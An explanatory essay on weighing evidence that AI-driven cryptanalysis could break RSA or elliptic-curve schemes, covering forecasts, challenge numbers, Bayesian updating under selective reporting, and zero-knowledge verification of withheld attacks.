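In July 2025, the 102 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* (2020) gave a median date of January 2040 for such a machine first factoring one of the RSA challenge numbers, with a 25% chance by May 2032. These dates are close to the October 2024 answers about RSA keys, so forecasters were probably thinking mainly of quantum computers both times. According to Bashir's *From 2052 to 2034* (2025), the quantum date had moved to 2034 by November 2025. All these forecasts predate the attacks AI found in 2026, so they are a poor guide to what AI will do on ordinary computers.

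### Observations that should raise the estimate

Evidence should change the estimate if it would be much more likely if a cryptographic break were coming than if one were not. The best evidence would be a solution to a public challenge that known methods could not have solved. The RSA challenge numbers, which RSA Laboratories began publishing in 1991, are each the product of two secret primes. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both factors of the challenge number of that name, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

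The factors don't reveal how somebody found them, and this can mislead people. When a researcher announced the factoring of RSA-260, the post went viral, and Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, had to ask whether the researcher had really used only "good old pencil and paper". The size of the number is a better clue. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring website, extrapolates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 by the known method. The usual formula for that method gives these rough figures:

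| Challenge number | Work compared with RSA-896 | Processor-years |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-1024 | 30 times | 900 |
| RSA-1536 | 3 million times | 90 million |
| RSA-2048 | 35 billion times | 1 trillion |

A rich company could factor RSA-1024 without any new idea, but factoring RSA-1536 would almost certainly require one. The company Certicom published similar challenges for elliptic curves in 1997. A million machines, each doing a trillion steps a second, would take well over a thousand years to solve one of its 191-bit challenges by the best known general method. A solution would therefore be strong evidence of a better method.

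A key taken from a real device is weaker evidence, because the device may have generated it badly. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a draft page that tracks claims about RSA, reports that in 2012 researchers recovered private keys for tens of thousands of network devices that had used too little randomness. Some devices shared a prime with another device. If two public keys are 3,233 and 3,127, an attacker can find their shared prime, 53, in three divisions with Euclid's method for finding common factors, without having to factor either key separately.

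The next strongest evidence would be an attack that runs on ordinary computers and lowers the security level of keys people use, even if it needs too much computation to carry out. Suppose somebody showed that P-256 has 100 bits of security instead of 128. The doubters think that decades of study have found nearly everything important about such schemes, and a loss of 28 bits would be hard to reconcile with that.

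A report that an attack needs less computing power can mislead if it leaves out memory or applies only to an unusual way of using a cryptographic scheme. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) is an example. According to the headline, the attack is within reach of states, but the summary describes it as "not very practical yet". Textbook RSA also omits the padding normally added to each message, so an attack on it won't necessarily work against RSA as banks use it.

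Repeated gains against one scheme are also informative, especially if they are getting bigger. If successive attacks cut a scheme from 128 bits of security to 118, 112 and 109, researchers may be approaching a limit, whereas cuts to 124, 115 and 98 show no sign of one. But more researchers tend to work on a scheme after someone weakens it, so some of the gains would come from the extra attention.

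The gains also have to build on each other. Three successive improvements in factoring would be much stronger evidence about 2048-bit keys than the RSA results of autumn 2026 combined. *Is RSA broken?* lists three factoring records that year, Ferreira reported the attack on the textbook version, and Google DeepMind's AI agents found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems, according to Newsroom America. But the records came from faster engineering, and the other results concerned an unusual form of RSA and a key size that is already too small.

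The weakest of the four observations is that a less capable model has independently rediscovered an attack. This suggests that the attack was fairly easy to find, so stronger models may find harder ones. It also means other people will probably find the attack soon. A rediscovery is much better evidence if it happens before the attack is announced, because the announcement reveals that there is something to find, and hints about where to look may reach the model.

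### Observations that should lower it

A large, well-documented search that finds nothing should lower the estimate. The drop should be small if the model gave up early, as Claude first did on AES, or if it would probably have missed a break even if one existed.

A proof that an attack is impossible would be better still, but such proofs cover only attackers limited to certain operations. In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that an attacker who can add and compare points on an elliptic curve, but can't use their coordinates, needs about 2^128 steps on a curve the size of P-256. Unlike most results in complexity theory, this one applies to the sizes people use. But the same proof also covers discrete logarithms in modular arithmetic, where real attacks are much faster because they use the fact that ordinary numbers split into small primes. The proof should therefore lower the estimated chance of a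 P-256 break only to the extent that the curve's coordinates are useless to an attacker.

Completing the migration away from elliptic curves lowers the estimate, even though the curves are no harder to break, because a break no longer affects a widely used primitive once browsers and banks stop accepting them. The estimate for their replacement then matters more. An unusually fast migration, such as the one Anthropic and OpenAI have planned, can be a sign that the old scheme is weak.

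### A worked update

Suppose the estimated probability of a break starts at 5%, and a search has a 40% chance of producing an impressive result if a break is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. These figures are invented. In 1,000 such situations, 50 lead to a break, and the impressive result appears in 20 of them. It also appears in 95 of the other 950. Seeing the result should therefore raise the estimate to 20 / (20 + 95), or about 17%.

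This calculation assumes that the company ran one search and would have reported it whatever the result. If it instead ran ten searches and would announce only an impressive result, the chance of getting at least one to announce is 1 − 0.6^10, or 99%, when a break is coming, and 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, when it isn't. The announcement is then only about 1.5 times as likely when a break is coming, rather than four times.

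| Searches run | Chance of an announcement if a break is coming | If it isn't | Estimate after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 78% | 27% | 13% |
| 10 | 99% | 65% | 7% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 96% | 5% |

A complete record of all ten searches would be far more useful. If only one had succeeded, the estimate should fall to about 0.5%, because more would probably have succeeded if a break were coming. If four had succeeded, it should rise to 54%. Real searches by one model would overlap, so the estimate should move less than this, but the same announcement could still justify raising or lowering it, depending on what the company left out.

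Secrecy filters the evidence in the opposite direction, so the absence of a published break shouldn't reassure anybody if companies would withhold one.

People also count the same rumour more than once. Aaronson wrote on November 30 that he couldn't trace the chain of custody of the rumours he had heard. That morning, Germany's information security agency said it was reviewing claims that somebody had broken RSA-2048. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) presented this as a warning from the agency that RSA "may have been cracked". But the agency was responding to the rumour, so its review was not extra evidence that the rumour was true.

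America 2.0 changes its rating only for evidence that others can check, such as a published method, a working demonstration or an official warning. On November 28 it gave a "low" rating to the claim that AI had broken RSA. This rule is sensible for a news page but too strict for a bank planning its next five years, because by the time somebody demonstrates a break on real keys, the bank will have lost the time it needed to prepare.

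### Publishing what failed

CIRG asks AI laboratories to document their failed searches because it wants a complete record. Its own assessment of the lattice results shows why this would help. CIRG counts Anthropic's failed search as evidence but gives no figure for how hard the company looked.

A useful report of an AI cryptanalysis attempt would name the exact scheme and key size, the model, the computing budget and the methods the model tried. A laboratory could also measure how often its searches miss weaknesses by planting some in copies of a cipher and checking whether the same model finds them on the same budget. If the model missed nine out of ten, its failure to break the real cipher would offer little reassurance.

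Laboratories have some reason not to publish their failed searches. A rival could use a list of failed methods to see which ones are left to try. Also, if a company regularly reported failed searches on nine major schemes and nothing on the tenth, everyone would suspect that it had found a weakness there. It could avoid this by confidentially giving the complete record to a trusted group such as CIRG, although the public would then have to rely on the group's summary.

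### Checking a break without seeing the method

Some of the breaks that AI models report will be wrong, as Green warned in July. As an invented example, suppose models report 100 breaks, of which five are genuine, and reviewers accept all five and reject 90% of the false ones. Nine or ten false breaks would still pass review, so only about a third of the accepted breaks would be real.

An attack that is practical to run is easy to check in secret. For RSA, a checker generates a new key, sends the public half to the company claiming the attack, and waits for the private half. For elliptic curves, nobody has to be trusted with the answer. The checker can hash the next day's newspaper headline to choose a point on P-256 and ask for its discrete logarithm. Nobody could have prepared the answer in advance, and a correct one is easy to verify. If the attack needs too much computation to run at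 full size, the company can solve the problem on a smaller curve much faster than known methods allow, though outsiders would then have to guess how well the attack scales.

Publishing a hash of the paper shows only that the company had a particular document on a particular date, and the document could still be wrong. The company should add a long random string before hashing so that nobody can recover the contents by guessing, as somebody did with the title of Anthropic's lattice paper.

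A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, a program could add two secret numbers and prove that the total is 5 without showing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, used such a proof for an improved quantum attack. They estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than in earlier work, would be enough to recover a key of the kind Bitcoin uses in about nine minutes. They withheld the circuit, which is the sequence of quantum operations, and proved that they had one of the stated size:

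1. They published a hash of the secret circuit, so they couldn't change it later.
2. They used the circuit itself to generate about 9,000 random test inputs, so they couldn't simply pick easy ones.
3. A public program ran the circuit on those inputs, checked that it added points on the curve correctly, and counted the operations and qubits.
4. Other software produced a short proof that the program had run and given those results.

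A circuit that was wrong on one input in a thousand would pass all the tests only about once in 8,000 attempts. The tests cover only point addition, which an ordinary computer can simulate, but that step accounts for most of the computation in the attack. An AI company with an attack that runs on ordinary computers might be able to prove only that the attack works on smaller keys.

The proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a better result two weeks later. One bug let it hide the most resource-intensive type of operation from the counter, so the proof certified that its circuit used none of these operations when it used about six million. Another bug let it erase qubits in a way no quantum computer can. Google has fixed the program, and its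 scientific claims still stand.

The method also didn't stay secret for long. Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that need similar resources about two months after the proof appeared. Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, a member of that team, thinks such proofs will usually fail to protect a method, because they attract attention to the problem and show other researchers that a solution exists. A thief or a hostile government can also learn from them whose secrets are worth taking.

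Gidney now favours open publication, which is easier to accept for an attack that needs a quantum computer nobody has built than for one that somebody could run the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI have already said that they hold unpublished weaknesses, so they bear some of the risks Gidney describes, but they have given the public no way to check the claim.
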